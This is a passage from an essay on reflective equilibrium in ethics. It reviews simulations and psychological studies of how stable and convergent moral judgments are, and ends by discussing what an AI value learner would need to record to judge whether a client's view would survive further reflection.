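The first and last rows fit Freivogel's explanation. But faithfulness is also much higher in the first row, and holding on to initial judgments preserves initial differences. In the two middle rows, where faithfulness is the same, raising systematicity from 0.20 to 0.35 did not increase agreement. Systematicity probably helps when its weight is large, but it then also encourages trimming, so two people may agree because each has discarded whatever did not fit the same simple rule.

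### Can reflection lead anywhere?

Some critics fear that almost any view could be in equilibrium. Freivogel tested this by running the process from every possible set of initial judgments, 2,186 of them, in each of 30 random structures. In a typical structure, about 870 of these sets led to at least one full equilibrium, but together they reached only 22 different end states. Many people who began with different judgments would therefore finish with the same ones.

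The results are less reassuring for individual sentences, because in every structure each sentence belonged to some end state and its negation to another. Whatever answer one person reaches, someone with a different starting point could be in full equilibrium with the opposite answer. Ties alone almost never had this effect. Only 8 of 30,879 runs had end states that together included every sentence and its negation.

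Since the sentences have no content, we cannot use these figures to estimate how often Marta and her neighbours would agree about inheritance. The starting points are random, whereas neighbours share an upbringing and many convictions, which might make them agree more. But the two people in each simulated pair share their weights and their views about what implies what, and real people often disagree about both. Freivogel points out that larger topics offer more opportunities for ties. One detailed application of the method, to a precautionary principle, involved over a hundred elements. Giving some judgments more credibility than others might break some of those ties.

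The simulations also do not test whether the order of cases and arguments matters. At each step the program compares every possible theory, or every possible set of judgments, at once, so only ties can make the result depend on the route taken. The study does show that the method's rules do not guarantee a single result, even for a tireless reasoner with a small topic and fixed standards.

### People who start from the same rule

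*Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) presents a model in which people consider one case at a time. A case is a list of yes-or-no features. A rule consists of a model case and a tolerance, which is the number of features by which another case may differ from the model case and still fall under the rule. For some cases, people have an intuition that the rule should include or exclude them.

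Suppose four people start with the same rule: a child deserves a larger share of an estate if their case differs from a model case in at most one of four features. In the model case, a daughter gave up paid work, nursed her mother and lived in her mother's house, but her mother promised her nothing. The four people then hear about Greta, who kept her job but nursed her mother, lived with her and was promised a larger share. All four feel that Greta deserves more, but the rule excludes her because her case differs from the model in two features. Each person responds to this conflict differently, which affects what they conclude about two further cases. Hugo lived in his mother's house, but he didn't give up work or nurse her, and she promised him nothing. Irma gave up work, nursed her mother and was promised a larger share, but lived elsewhere.

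| Response to Greta's case | Hugo | Irma |
|---|---|---|
| Change the model daughter to one who kept her job | Larger share | No larger share |
| Change the model daughter to one who had a promise | No larger share | Larger share |
| Allow two differences instead of one | Larger share | Larger share |
| Set aside the feeling about Greta | No larger share | No larger share |

All four people began with the same rule and the same intuition, and none made a mistake by the method's standards. Between them, they now hold every possible combination of views about Hugo and Irma.

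The order of cases also matters. Jonas gave up his job and lived in the house but did no nursing, and his mother promised him nothing. Nobody has an intuition about his case. If he comes up before Greta, the original rule gives him a larger share, since he differs from the model case only in the nursing. In Baumgaertner and Lassiter's model, people never reopen a case they have settled. Jonas and Greta differ in three features, so no model case is within one feature of both. Once Jonas is included, nobody can include Greta just by changing the model case. If Greta comes up first, either way of changing the model case to include her excludes Jonas.

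Baumgaertner and Lassiter simulated groups of ten people who did not communicate. When the ten started with different rules, they ended in nearly ten different equilibria on average. They diverged less when they started from the same rule, but the divergence grew as more cases came with intuitions, because each conflict between an intuition and the rule gave them another choice to make. The groups converged well only when their members shared much else, including the order of cases, their habits for resolving conflicts and a ranking of which features matter most. Agreement was more likely when the intuitions clustered around a feature that every acceptable case must have, but only if few cases came with intuitions.

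People who preferred to change the tolerance agreed more often than those who preferred to change the model case. Some of that agreement is to be expected, because someone who keeps the model case fixed has only a handful of tolerances to choose from. Some of these people ended up with a rule so strict that it accepted no cases.

Baumgaertner and Lassiter argue that their simplifications favour the method, so real people should do no better. That is fair for individuals reaching an equilibrium, which the model guarantees, but doubtful for agreement between people. The model does not let anyone reopen a case, so the chance effects of early cases become permanent. If Marta could reconsider Jonas's case after hearing about Greta's, the order of the two might matter much less. The model gives strong reason to think that people can diverge from the same starting point, but it does not show how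 far they would diverge if they could revisit earlier cases.

Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that communities reach agreement mainly through interaction. Courts follow precedent, for example, and philosophy teachers tell students which verdict on a thought experiment most people accept. Both practices reduce the number of end states. But when students adopt a verdict because their teacher reported it, their agreement is not independent evidence that reflection leads to that verdict.

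### Does divergence undermine justification?

Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath raised this problem in *Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?* (2010). They grant, for the sake of argument, that each person has a single equilibrium, but deny that different people would share it. One might expect a good method of inquiry to lead rational people who follow it perfectly to agree in the end. Reflective equilibrium lets them disagree, perhaps radically, if they start from different judgments, and it would then be too weak to justify their conclusions. Kelly and McGrath propose that inquirers begin only with judgments they are already justified in holding. But better starting points might not be enough, because in Baumgaertner and Lassiter's simulations even people with the same rule, intuitions and order of cases could diverge.

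The argument depends on requiring the method to produce agreement. If there is one correct answer to how Marta's neighbour's estate should be divided, a method that leads careful people to opposite answers must lead some of them to a wrong one. But people can be justified in believing something false, just as two juries can reasonably reach opposite verdicts if they have heard different evidence.

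Pluralists therefore accept that several equilibria can be justified. Catherine Elgin holds this view, and so does Freivogel, who ties justification to a person's "epistemic situation", meaning their topic, initial judgments, background theories and the weight they give to different aims. According to Freivogel, even two people in the same situation may both be justified if they settle on different but equally good positions.

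T. M. Scanlon gives disagreement a larger role in his reply to the charge of relativism. When Marta meets someone with a different equilibrium, she should ask why they diverged. If he started from other judgments, she has to consider whether his are correct and whether he was right to reject hers. As Freivogel notes, Scanlon and Folke Tersman both stress that known disagreement may upset an equilibrium. On this view, Marta can't dismiss the other person's conclusion by saying that each of them is justified in their own way.

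Pluralism seems more convincing when people start from different judgments than when they differ only because of a tie. If Marta trusts her judgment about the nursing and her neighbour does not share it, she has a reason for her conclusion that he lacks. Ines has no such reason to prefer division by need over equal shares, since the same judgments supported both equally well. She may be justified in acting on either rule if someone has to divide the Bergs' estate today. But once she knows about the tie, it is hard to see how she could justifiably tell the poorer sister's lawyer with confidence that equal shares would be wrong.

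### Running the process again

Marta can test whether her result depends on the route she took by starting again from the list of judgments she wrote down before considering any principle. She takes the cases and arguments in a different order and, wherever two revisions seemed about equally good, makes the one she passed over the first time. She should keep the list and her standards fixed. If she also changes how much she values simplicity, she will not know whether the route or the new standard produced the new result. After each run, she should go back over the earlier arguments to check that they no longer lead her to revise anything.

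Five arguments can be ordered in 120 ways and ten in more than 3.6 million, so she can't try every order and would have to choose some at random. If even one rerun ends somewhere else, her first equilibrium was not the only one available. If every rerun ends in the same place, there may still be another equilibrium. When one order in twenty leads to a different end state, twenty random reruns will miss it more than a third of the time.

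Marta also can't forget an argument before hearing it again, and she may steer each run towards the conclusion she already holds. She could partly avoid these problems by asking several people who share her initial judgments to work through the arguments in different orders, although their other beliefs and ways of resolving conflicts would differ from hers.

Marta's report should list all the end states she found, along with the starting judgments and standards that led to them. Freivogel similarly recommends reporting equilibria relative to the situation in which someone reached them. For each question, Marta can then say whether every run gave the same answer, some gave opposite answers, or some gave none. Ines would report two end states. In both, the Cohen twins should inherit equally, but the two differ on the Bergs and the Duartes, and each leaves one estate undecided. She can say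 that her view of the twins does not depend on how she breaks the tie, but she has tested it only against the rules of need and equal shares. If someone proposes that the eldest child should inherit everything, she will have to run the process again, because that rule would presumably favour the twin who was born first.

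## Measuring stability in people: repetition, framing and counterarguments

Researchers can restart a formal model from Ines's five judgments any number of times, because earlier runs do not affect later ones. People remember their earlier answers, and they also get tired, misread questions and change their minds between tests. Psychologists who study how firmly people hold moral views have mostly asked them the same question twice. Some have changed the order or wording of the questions, and a few have given people a reason to reconsider.

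### Persistence with and without stability

Persistence does not imply stability under further reflection, or the reverse, so four combinations are possible.

| | Would survive new challenges | Would not survive them |
|---|---|---|
| **Still held years later** | Rosa, a solicitor, thinks a lawyer must never take money from a dead client's account. For thirty years colleagues have tried hard cases on her, and no further case or argument would move her. | Victor thinks the eldest son should always run the family farm. Everyone in his village agrees. He would give up the view the first time his daughter asked him to defend it. |
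| **No longer held** | Clara read both sides of the debate about selling kidneys as a student and concluded that people may sell them. Nothing else she could have read would have changed her mind. She has since forgotten her reasons and now says what her colleagues say. | Tom left a cinema convinced that keeping pets is wrong. The conviction had gone by Thursday, and any friend could have talked him out of it on the way home. |

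An interviewer who asked each of them the same question twice, years apart, would group Rosa with Victor and Clara with Tom. To tell Rosa from Victor, the interviewer would have to challenge both. Clara is harder to identify because her view needed to be challenged while she still held it, but the interviewer could give her her old notes. If she reads them and returns to her former view, she probably lost it by forgetting rather than by finding a better argument.

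### Asking the same question again

If an experimenter asks people the same moral question twice without giving them a reason to change their answers, some will change them anyway. The share who do is a noise baseline. Without this baseline, an experimenter who presents an argument and sees 14% of people switch sides cannot tell whether the argument had any effect.

Researchers have measured this baseline with two kinds of case. Helzer and colleagues (2017) and Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (*How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, 2022) used sacrificial dilemmas, such as whether to divert a trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (*On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, 2024) asked people which of two patients should get the only available kidney, and Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (*Moral Change or Noise?*, 2025) did the same with many more people.

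| Study | People analysed | Sessions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helzer and colleagues | 122 | Two, at least 8 days apart | Correlation of 0.66 between people's average answers in the two sessions |
| Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong | 288, then 241 | Three, each 6–8 days apart | 14% of ratings changed sides between the first two sessions, and 12% between the last two |
| Boerstler and colleagues, larger study | 52 | Up to ten in two weeks | 12–14% of answers departed from the person's usual answer in cases that divided people, and 1% or less in easy cases |
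| Keswani and colleagues | 404 | Three to five in up to two weeks | 6–20% of answers departed from the person's usual answer, depending on the case |

Helzer's correlation shows that people who approved of more sacrifices than others in the first session tended to do so again in the second. It shows less about whether their particular judgments stayed the same, because someone who approved of two sacrifices out of five both times, but a different two each time, would look perfectly consistent.

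Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong therefore looked at each dilemma separately. People rated six proposed acts, each of which would kill one person so that others could live, on a scale from 1 (the agent definitely should do it) to 7 (definitely should not), with "Neither" in the middle. A week later they rated the same acts again, with the characters' names changed to make the stories harder to recognise. The correlations for single dilemmas also averaged 0.66, but about half of all ratings changed. Some 14% of ratings changed sides, moving by an average of 3.56 points, more than half the scale. Another 11%, approximately, moved onto or off the midpoint.

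The percentages in the table can't be compared directly, because Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong compared answers on two occasions, while the kidney researchers counted departures from each person's most common answer. If Marta gives her usual answer 86% of the time, and each answer is independent of the last, she departs from it 14% of the time, but two of her answers will differ about 24% of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14). An experimenter needs a baseline that uses the same questions, scale and way of counting.

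In the kidney studies, people changed their answers more often when the choice was closer. In one easy comparison, both patients would gain ten years of life, but one was fitter and had waited seven years for a kidney rather than one. Almost everyone chose that patient every time. In a harder comparison, one patient would gain twenty years instead of ten and could work longer hours afterwards, but the other had waited longer and had an elderly dependant. People split 53% to 47%, and individuals departed from their own usual answer about 14% of the time. Boerstler and colleagues used each person's other choices to estimate how much weight that person gave to factors such as waiting time and years gained. The closer two patients scored on those weights, the less consistently the person chose between them.

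Some of this inconsistency may not reflect any change of view. People in the kidney studies could not answer that both patients had an equal claim. Someone who firmly believed this would still have to pick one, and might pick the other next time. This explanation works less well for the sacrificial dilemmas, where people could choose "Neither" but often switched from one side to the other without choosing it.

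Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main cause either. In their larger study, Boerstler and colleagues asked people to confirm each choice, and people changed it less than 2% of the time. Answers that departed from a person's usual choice also took longer, averaging 13.7 seconds in the harder comparison above, against 9.1 for the usual answer. People seem to have hesitated over these cases, as they would if they found them close.

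Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong brought people back for a third session to test whether the changes came from reflection, as a defender of reflective equilibrium might hope. A rating changed for a good reason should usually last, but ratings that had changed once were more likely to change again. People who scored higher on a test of open-minded thinking did not change their ratings more often. Nearly half the participants said they had thought about the dilemmas or discussed them between sessions, but only 16% said they had changed their minds as a result. That 16% accounted for about a fifth of the ratings that changed sides. Most of the changes therefore have no known connection with a reason, though the true share that do could be higher because, as Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong acknowledge, people do not always know why they change their minds.

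These findings raise a problem for anyone who tests principles against judgments about cases. As Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong point out, two incompatible judgments about the same act in the same circumstances cannot both be correct. If Marta would have given the opposite verdict last Tuesday, she has no obvious basis for using today's verdict to reject a principle. Starting from general moral statements may not help her, because Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, found that answers to two moral questionnaires were about as stable as judgments about sacrificial dilemmas.

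But the problem is more serious for some judgments than others. In the sacrificial dilemmas, 46% of people never changed sides between the first two sessions, and the easy kidney cases produced hardly any changes. Marta could judge the same case on several days before relying on her verdict, and give less weight to verdicts that change. She should still keep those verdicts on her list, for the reasons that count against Rawls's filter.

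Even a change that lasts can be hard to interpret. Keswani and colleagues found that the people with the steadiest answers relied on fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on. We can't tell from the choices alone whether these people had worked out what mattered to them or had grown tired of comparing eight features sixty times per session. Their later answers are the better guide to their values if they had worked out what mattered, but their earlier answers are better if they were tired.

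Repeating a question can show how much a person's answers vary when nobody challenges them, and whether a view has lasted a week or two. Victor would pass this test perfectly.

### Changing the order and the wording

To find out whether the order of two cases affects what people think of them, experimenters have to vary the order and see whether the answers differ, because repeating both cases in the same order will not reveal the effect. They can test for effects of wording by describing the same case in different words and comparing the answers.

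In *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman examined whether philosophers resist such influences. They tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each person rated two ways of saving five people from a runaway boxcar. One was to flip a switch that would divert it towards a single person. The other was to put someone in its path, either by pushing them or by dropping them through a trapdoor.

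People thought worse of flipping the switch if they had already considered pushing or dropping someone. They gave the switch an average rating of 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, on a scale from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). When they saw the switch first, 24% rated pushing and switching as morally equal, compared with 45% when they saw the push first. A philosopher who uses people's verdicts to decide whether the two acts differ morally could therefore get different evidence depending on which case people see first.

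Half the participants received instructions to reflect by considering arguments on both sides and how they would respond to variants of the case. They also had to wait 15 seconds after reading each case. They took about twice as long as the others and were less likely to rate the two acts as equal, so the instructions had some effect on their judgments. But the order of the cases affected their judgments just as much as it affected the others'. Philosophers were no less affected than other academics, even if they specialised in ethics or said they already had a stable opinion about these cases. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* reports that other researchers have since confirmed that order affects moral philosophers' judgments.

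Wording had an even larger effect. Schwitzgebel and Cushman described a disaster that would kill several hundred people and asked participants to choose between saving some of them for certain and taking a gamble that might save everyone or no one. Among philosophers, 79% took the gamble when the options stated how many people would die, and 32% did when the same options stated how many would be saved. Among the other academics, the figures were 83% and 43%.

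A possible defence is that the two descriptions differ slightly in meaning. David Mandel suggests that people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", and "400 people will die" as "at least 400". On that reading, it makes sense to prefer the certain option in the first case and the gamble in the second. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then have had the same effect whether a scenario came first or second. But people's answers were closer to an even split in the second scenario, after they had seen a similar one with the opposite wording.

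Different people saw the two versions, so we cannot tell from these results which individuals would have changed their answers. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, argue that such comparisons cannot by themselves give an accurate estimate of how common framing effects are. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the difference between 79% and 32% implies that the wording would have changed the choice of at least 47% of philosophers. The true share could be higher, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. To find out, an experimenter has to show both versions to the same person and compare the changes with that person's noise baseline. Without that baseline, some ordinary wavering will look like an effect of the wording.

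The method of asking, as well as the wording, can affect people's moral judgments. In *Moral preference reversals*, Landy, Lemli and colleagues ran six studies with 719 participants in total and found that people's ranking of two acts as more or less moral could reverse, depending on the task they used to express their judgment and on how they evaluated the acts. Someone who claims that a person's ranking is stable should therefore check that it holds across different kinds of question.

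It is less clear that order effects would survive a full process of reflection. Schwitzgebel and Cushman analysed the rating people gave as each case came up. They did not ask people to rate the first case again after seeing the second, as anyone following the method of reflective equilibrium ought to do. Someone who has just condemned pushing a man to his death may notice a feature of the switch case that she would otherwise have missed. If she then reconsidered both cases, she might reach the same views as someone who had started with the switch. If she did not, her equilibrium would be route dependent.

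The evidence that such effects spread to principles is limited and mixed. In a 2012 study, Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that the order of cases influenced whether philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect, which holds that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect. This effect did not reappear in the later study, where 59% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine if the switch came first and 62% if it came second. However, responses to another principle did shift. Among philosophers who had read about the trapdoor, 32% said that harming one person face to face to help several others was morally better than harming someone less directly, compared with 22% of those who had read about the push.

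### Giving people a reason to change

Reordering and rewording test whether a view depends on things that ought not to matter, but not whether it would survive a good objection. Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015), in *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*, came closer to testing this by using a case that conflicts with the principle that in life-or-death situations one should always take "whatever means necessary to save the most lives". Most people agree with this principle, but most also think that a surgeon must not kill a healthy patient to give his organs to five others.

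In the first experiment, some participants judged the surgeon's case and others judged a case with no moral content. Both groups then used an unmarked slider to rate their agreement with the principle, which appeared among several unrelated statements. Those who had judged the surgeon's case agreed with the principle less. The difference remained when participants rated the principle again about six hours later.

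People might have remembered roughly where they had put the slider that morning and wanted to seem consistent. In a second experiment, Horne and colleagues therefore asked some participants about the principle only after the delay. Those who had read about the surgeon still agreed with it less than those who had not. If one participant were picked at random from each group, there was a 67% chance that the one who had not read about the surgeon would agree more, compared with 50% if reading about the surgeon had no effect.

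The result is encouraging for the method of reflective equilibrium, because people seem to have revised a principle in response to a case without being told to. But the evidence has weaknesses. Only about a third of participants returned for the second part of each experiment. Those who left had given similar ratings to those who stayed, although this was less clear in the second experiment. Nobody rated the principle before reading about the surgeon, so Horne and colleagues inferred the change from the difference between groups. And some people may not have thought of murder when they first read "whatever means necessary". The surgeon's case would then have changed what they took the sentence to mean without changing their moral view.

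The surgeon's case is also a narrow challenge. It shows people a conflict between a principle and a judgment they already hold, as Marta's friend did with her rule about inheritance, but it gives them no rival principle and no theory about why the judgment might be mistaken. A utilitarian philosopher might have offered both and persuaded some of them to keep the principle and give up the judgment.

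In *Reasons Probably Won't Change Your Mind* (2018), Matthew Stanley and colleagues asked participants to choose between two options in a moral dilemma and then read reasons for the option they had chosen, reasons for the other option, or both. When participants decided again, those who had read only opposing reasons were slightly more likely to switch than those who had read only supporting ones. Most people kept their first choice whichever reasons they had read. Participants also tended to rate the reasons for their own choice as better.

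The ratings of the reasons suggest that this is not evidence that moral decisions are stable. A person who dismisses every opposing reason because it is on the other side has not exposed her view to a challenge. Her view persists, as Victor's might if he refused to listen to his daughter. A fair test would have to establish that she understood the argument and would have judged it by the same standard if it had supported her view. That is difficult because people's assessments of arguments can drift towards a verdict without their noticing, as happened in the experiments on legal decisions.

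People can also defend a view they never held. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg asked people to rate their agreement with moral statements on a paper survey. They then used a conjuring trick to reverse the meaning of two statements and asked people to explain their answers. Sixty-nine percent of participants missed at least one of the two reversals, a failure psychologists call choice blindness, and many gave coherent arguments for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier.

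Some participants may have misremembered their answers or had no firm view to begin with, so the experiment does not show that most people would abandon a considered conviction this easily. But it does show that a fluent defence is weak evidence that the speaker already held the view. To find out whether Marta still accepts her rule, her friend should ask her to decide some new cases as well as to explain herself.

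Brief prompts to reflect have not reliably changed people's moral judgments. Paxton, Ungar and Greene reported in 2012 that people gave more utilitarian answers to dilemmas after working through a few puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. FORRT's replication record, *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, lists two attempts to replicate the study, both of which failed. This fits Schwitzgebel and Cushman's finding that a short period of enforced reflection did not reduce the effect of order.

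Oktar, Lerner and colleagues (2023), in *Philosophy instruction changes views on moral controversies by decreasing reliance on intuition*, followed 137 students through a semester of moral philosophy at Princeton, along with 62 students who did not take the course. At the start and end of the semester, both groups rated the morality of practices such as eating meat, buying luxuries instead of giving to charity, and abortion. The course presented arguments and evidence on both sides.

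The comparison group's ratings also moved over several months, which provides a baseline for noise. The philosophy students' ratings moved further, by an extra 0.26 points on average on a seven-point scale, and the students were more likely to change sides. The course ran out of time for two of the original topics, seatbelt laws and vaccine mandates, and Oktar and colleagues observed no change in judgments about them. That suggests the students' judgments changed because of the arguments and discussions, not just because a semester had passed.

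Students chose whether to take the course, so the groups may have differed from the start, although Oktar and colleagues found no systematic differences in their initial views or thinking styles. The students might also have copied each other or their lecturer. But the lecturer kept his views private, and the class moved from broad agreement to greater division on meat and luxuries, where ratings changed most.

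Students who came to rely less on intuition were more likely to change their views. Those who came to rely more on deliberation became more confident but were no more likely to change their views. So a student's growing confidence in her view does not show that she has tested it more rigorously.

### The part of the wide condition that remains untested

The Princeton course comes closest to the wide condition. Students encountered arguments for rival positions, and the death penalty reading included a background theory, Galen Strawson's argument that nobody is ultimately responsible for what they do. But Oktar and colleagues did not record the students' principles, so they could not tell whether anyone's principles and judgments agreed at the start or end. They also had too few students to trace what happened on a single topic such as the death penalty. And they measured each view at the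 end of the course but did not test whether it would survive further arguments.

None of these studies presented a complete rival moral outlook, along with the background theories that support it, to people who had already reached a wide equilibrium. Facing such a rival is the central requirement of the wide condition. The experiments test parts of it separately, such as a single awkward case or a few reasons for the other side.

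Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong suggest giving people arguments against their own judgments between sessions, which is a useful first step. To test a wide equilibrium, researchers would have to begin with people who had already weighed several serious rivals to their own outlook. They would record each person's principles, judgments and relevant background theories on several occasions to learn how much these vary without a challenge. Then they would give half the group time to study a rival outlook that was new to them, and give the other half equally demanding material on an unrelated subject.

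If the people who studied the rival view changed no more than the others, the researchers would still have to find out whether they had understood it. The researchers could have each person explain the view to someone who accepts it, then ask the listener whether the explanation was fair. Rosa could probably do this with the colleagues who have argued with her about dead clients' money, but Victor has never had to explain any view of the farm except his own.

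## What a value learner would need to observe

A value learner is an AI system that infers what people value from their choices, statements or feedback, usually in order to advise them or act for them. If it saw only Victor's decisions about the farm, it could watch him for years without learning that he has never defended his view about it, which his daughter could find out in one conversation. It may become very good at predicting what Victor will do next and still be unable to predict whether he would do the same after hearing a good objection.

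### Three people who answer alike

Suppose a firm of solicitors uses a value learner to help clients write their wills. The system describes twenty families to three clients, Nadia, Piotr and Sven, and asks each how to divide each family's estate. In some families one child nursed a parent, and in others one child is much poorer than the rest. All three clients choose equal shares every time.

Nadia has thought about inheritance for years. She has considered division by need and extra shares for carers, and rejects both because she thinks parents should not leave behind a ranking of their children. Piotr chooses equal shares because everyone in his family does, and he has never wondered why. Sven used to believe that a child who nursed a parent should get more. Then he came across the rule of equal shares, liked how simple it was, and dropped his judgment about carers because the rule contradicted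 it.

The same twenty answers therefore fit a settled view, an unexamined habit and a trimmed view. If the system describes another family of the same kind, it can probably predict all three clients' answers, but it has no basis for predicting what they will say when someone objects. Piotr may change his mind as soon as his sister asks why a child who cannot work should get no more than a surgeon. Sven may return to his old judgment when a friend gives up a job to nurse a dying father. Nadia has already heard both objections. The difference matters to the solicitors because a will may take effect decades after the client signs it.

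### What choices leave open

Value learners that work from choices usually assume that people act to get what they value. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys two fields that make this assumption, one in economics and one in computer science. Both look for a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation. A person trying to maximise the total should behave roughly as the observed person did. This can work very well for prediction. In one application, a system learned from 110 million journeys how travellers trade off traffic, distance, safety and scenery, and its recommended routes improved by 16–24%. But Rawat and Rust emphasise that several reward functions can account for the same behaviour.

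For example, the learner could assume that Nadia places extra value on being in a certain situation, but also incurs a matching penalty beforehand for getting into it. The two cancel out, so she would behave exactly as before. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), the learner cannot distinguish reward functions that differ only in this way, however much behaviour it observes, unless it makes further assumptions.

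That difficulty arises even if Nadia reasons perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a more troubling result about people who may not. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. If π is the behaviour, every pair with p(R) = π fits it perfectly, and for any reward function at all there is some planner that yields π. Even if the learner knew what Sven would do in every possible situation, it could not tell from this which description of him is true:

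- He values equal shares and acts accordingly.
- He values extra shares for carers, but a weakness for simple rules leads him to choose equal shares.
- He values nothing and divides estates equally by reflex.
- He values unequal shares and always does the opposite of what he values.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest description doesn't solve this problem. The reflex is about as simple as any description that fits, and the perverse Sven is hardly more complicated than the sensible Sven he reverses. A description that most people would find reasonable, with an accurate list of Sven's biases, is longer. So the learner needs assumptions about how people reason and where they go wrong, and it can't get these from observation alone.

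The result also covers speech, since speaking is a kind of behaviour. Asking Sven for his reasons helps only if the learner assumes that he usually means what he says when he has nothing to gain by misleading it. This assumption seems modest. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about who is being irrational, so they must already share some assumptions like it.

Researchers disagree about how much choices reveal about a person's values. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) criticises AI research for adopting from economics the idea that behaviour reveals values. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025), a study of social preferences, reports that a model can infer the values behind a choice in fine detail from the choice itself. The two can be partly reconciled, because such a model has to start with assumptions about how people choose.

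Suppose the optimistic view is right, and the learner knows exactly how much weight each client gives to equality. The three weights could be identical, but they would only describe what Nadia, Piotr and Sven want now. Stability depends on what each of them would want after hearing more.

### Seven things to record

To claim that someone's view is stable under further reflection, a learner would need a good deal besides choices.

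| What the learner records | What it helps to rule out |
|---|---|
| Judgments about cases, on several days | The person answered at random or made up a view on the spot |
| Principles she endorses | The learner found a pattern in her answers that she would not accept as a principle |
| Background beliefs her principles rest on | All the support for her principles comes from the same few judgments |
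| Every revision, with her reason | Her views came to agree through trimming or unnoticed drift |
| Judgments she discarded, and whether they return | She stopped reporting a judgment that she still holds |
| Responses to challenges from several sides | Her view has lasted only because nobody questioned it |
| Results when cases and arguments come in other orders | She would have settled on a different view by another route |

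A value learner first needs to observe people's judgments, and the rest is of little use if their answers do not express a view. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examine people's ratings of AI outputs. Some raters have no opinion and answer anyway, and others form one on the spot from whatever catches their attention. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating items, rewording them and changing their order to check for consistency. In their data, removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts.

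Consistent answers can hide differences in what people mean by a word. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will look perfectly reliable, even if another rater takes it to mean "emotionally supportive". Similarly, a client who takes "fair share" to mean "equal share" will call equal shares fair in every family, whatever she thinks the children deserve. To detect this, the learner has to ask about the same idea in several ways. Piotr would pass all these tests, since his habit is consistent and he uses words as everyone else does.

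A learner can quickly fit a rule to twenty answers, but the client may not accept it as her principle. The learner should ask Nadia to state her own rule before proposing one, since she may otherwise just adopt the learner's wording. It should then ask which of her beliefs about families and property make the rule seem right, and which of those beliefs she would keep if she gave up a particular judgment. Nadia can answer these questions, but Piotr would have to invent his answers.

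Revisions have to be recorded as they happen, since people misremember their earlier opinions. Each entry should give the date, what the person had just heard, how confident she was before and after, and her reason for the change. Keswani and colleagues distinguish legitimate changes in moral preference, which an AI system ought to follow, from illegitimate ones, which it perhaps should ignore. A list of answers doesn't show which kind of change occurred. Sven's entry would show that he dropped his judgment about carers because it contradicted the rule of equal shares. The learner should then keep a record of the dropped judgment and check some months later whether he holds it again.

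The challenges have to come from people who favour need, people who favour carers and people who would abolish inheritance, because a view can withstand one group of critics for years and then give way to another. The learner also has to check that the client understood each challenge.

To estimate the results under other orders, the learner could compare several people who began with similar judgments. It might also build a model of Nadia and run it through thousands of orders, but the results would be evidence about her only if the model had already predicted how she responded to arguments that were new to her.

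All this would take weeks of a person's time. It is necessary for claiming that a moral view would survive further reflection, but not for recommending a route home.

### Sixty challenges without a revision

Suppose the learner puts sixty challenges to Nadia and she revises nothing. Let p be the share of challenges in some large pool that would make her revise her view, and suppose the learner draws n of them independently and at random. The probability that none of them moves her is

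(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%. Since ln(0.05) is close to −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, the bound is about 3/n. For sixty challenges, that is 3/60, or 5% (the exact figure is 4.9%). If more than 5% of the pool would unsettle Nadia, a run of sixty without a revision would have less than a one-in-twenty chance of occurring. To lower the bound to 1%, the learner would need about 300 challenges.

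Medical researchers use the same rule when no patient in a trial suffers a suspected side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to check how thoroughly investigators looked for the effect, how many patients took part, and for how long. The same advice applies to the learner. If it notices only half of Nadia's revisions, perhaps because she makes the others on the way home, the bound rises to about 10%.

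A learner can also count too many revisions. On hard dilemmas, roughly 12% of answers change sides when someone merely repeats the question. At that rate, the chance of sixty answers in a row without a change is about one in 2,000, so a learner that treated every changed answer as a revision would almost never find a stable view. It should count only changes that last and that the person gives a reason for, and this criterion should be set before the first challenge.

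The bound applies only to challenges like those in the pool. If the sixty challenges came from people who favour division by need, we can't infer from Nadia's record how she would respond to an argument for abolishing inheritance. The draws must also be independent. Sixty rewordings of six arguments may amount to little more than six challenges, for which the exact bound is 39%.

Even if only 5% of challenges would unsettle Nadia, there is a 64% chance that at least one of the next twenty will. She could therefore face sixty challenges without revising her view and still change her mind within the year.

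### Eighteen per cent against twelve

Suppose the learner has 400 judgments from many clients. It challenges 200 of them with an argument and just asks about the other 200 again. Clients revise 36 of the challenged judgments (18%) and 24 of the repeated ones (12%). The challenges seem to have caused some revisions, since repetition alone produced a rate of only 12%.

The standard error of the difference between the two percentages is

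√(0.18 × 0.82 / 200 + 0.12 × 0.88 / 200) ≈ 0.036

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the six-point difference, from about −1 to 13 points, so it includes zero. If challenges made no difference, chance would still produce a gap of six points or more, in either direction, about 9% of the time. By the usual 5% standard, these figures do not establish that the challenges had any effect.

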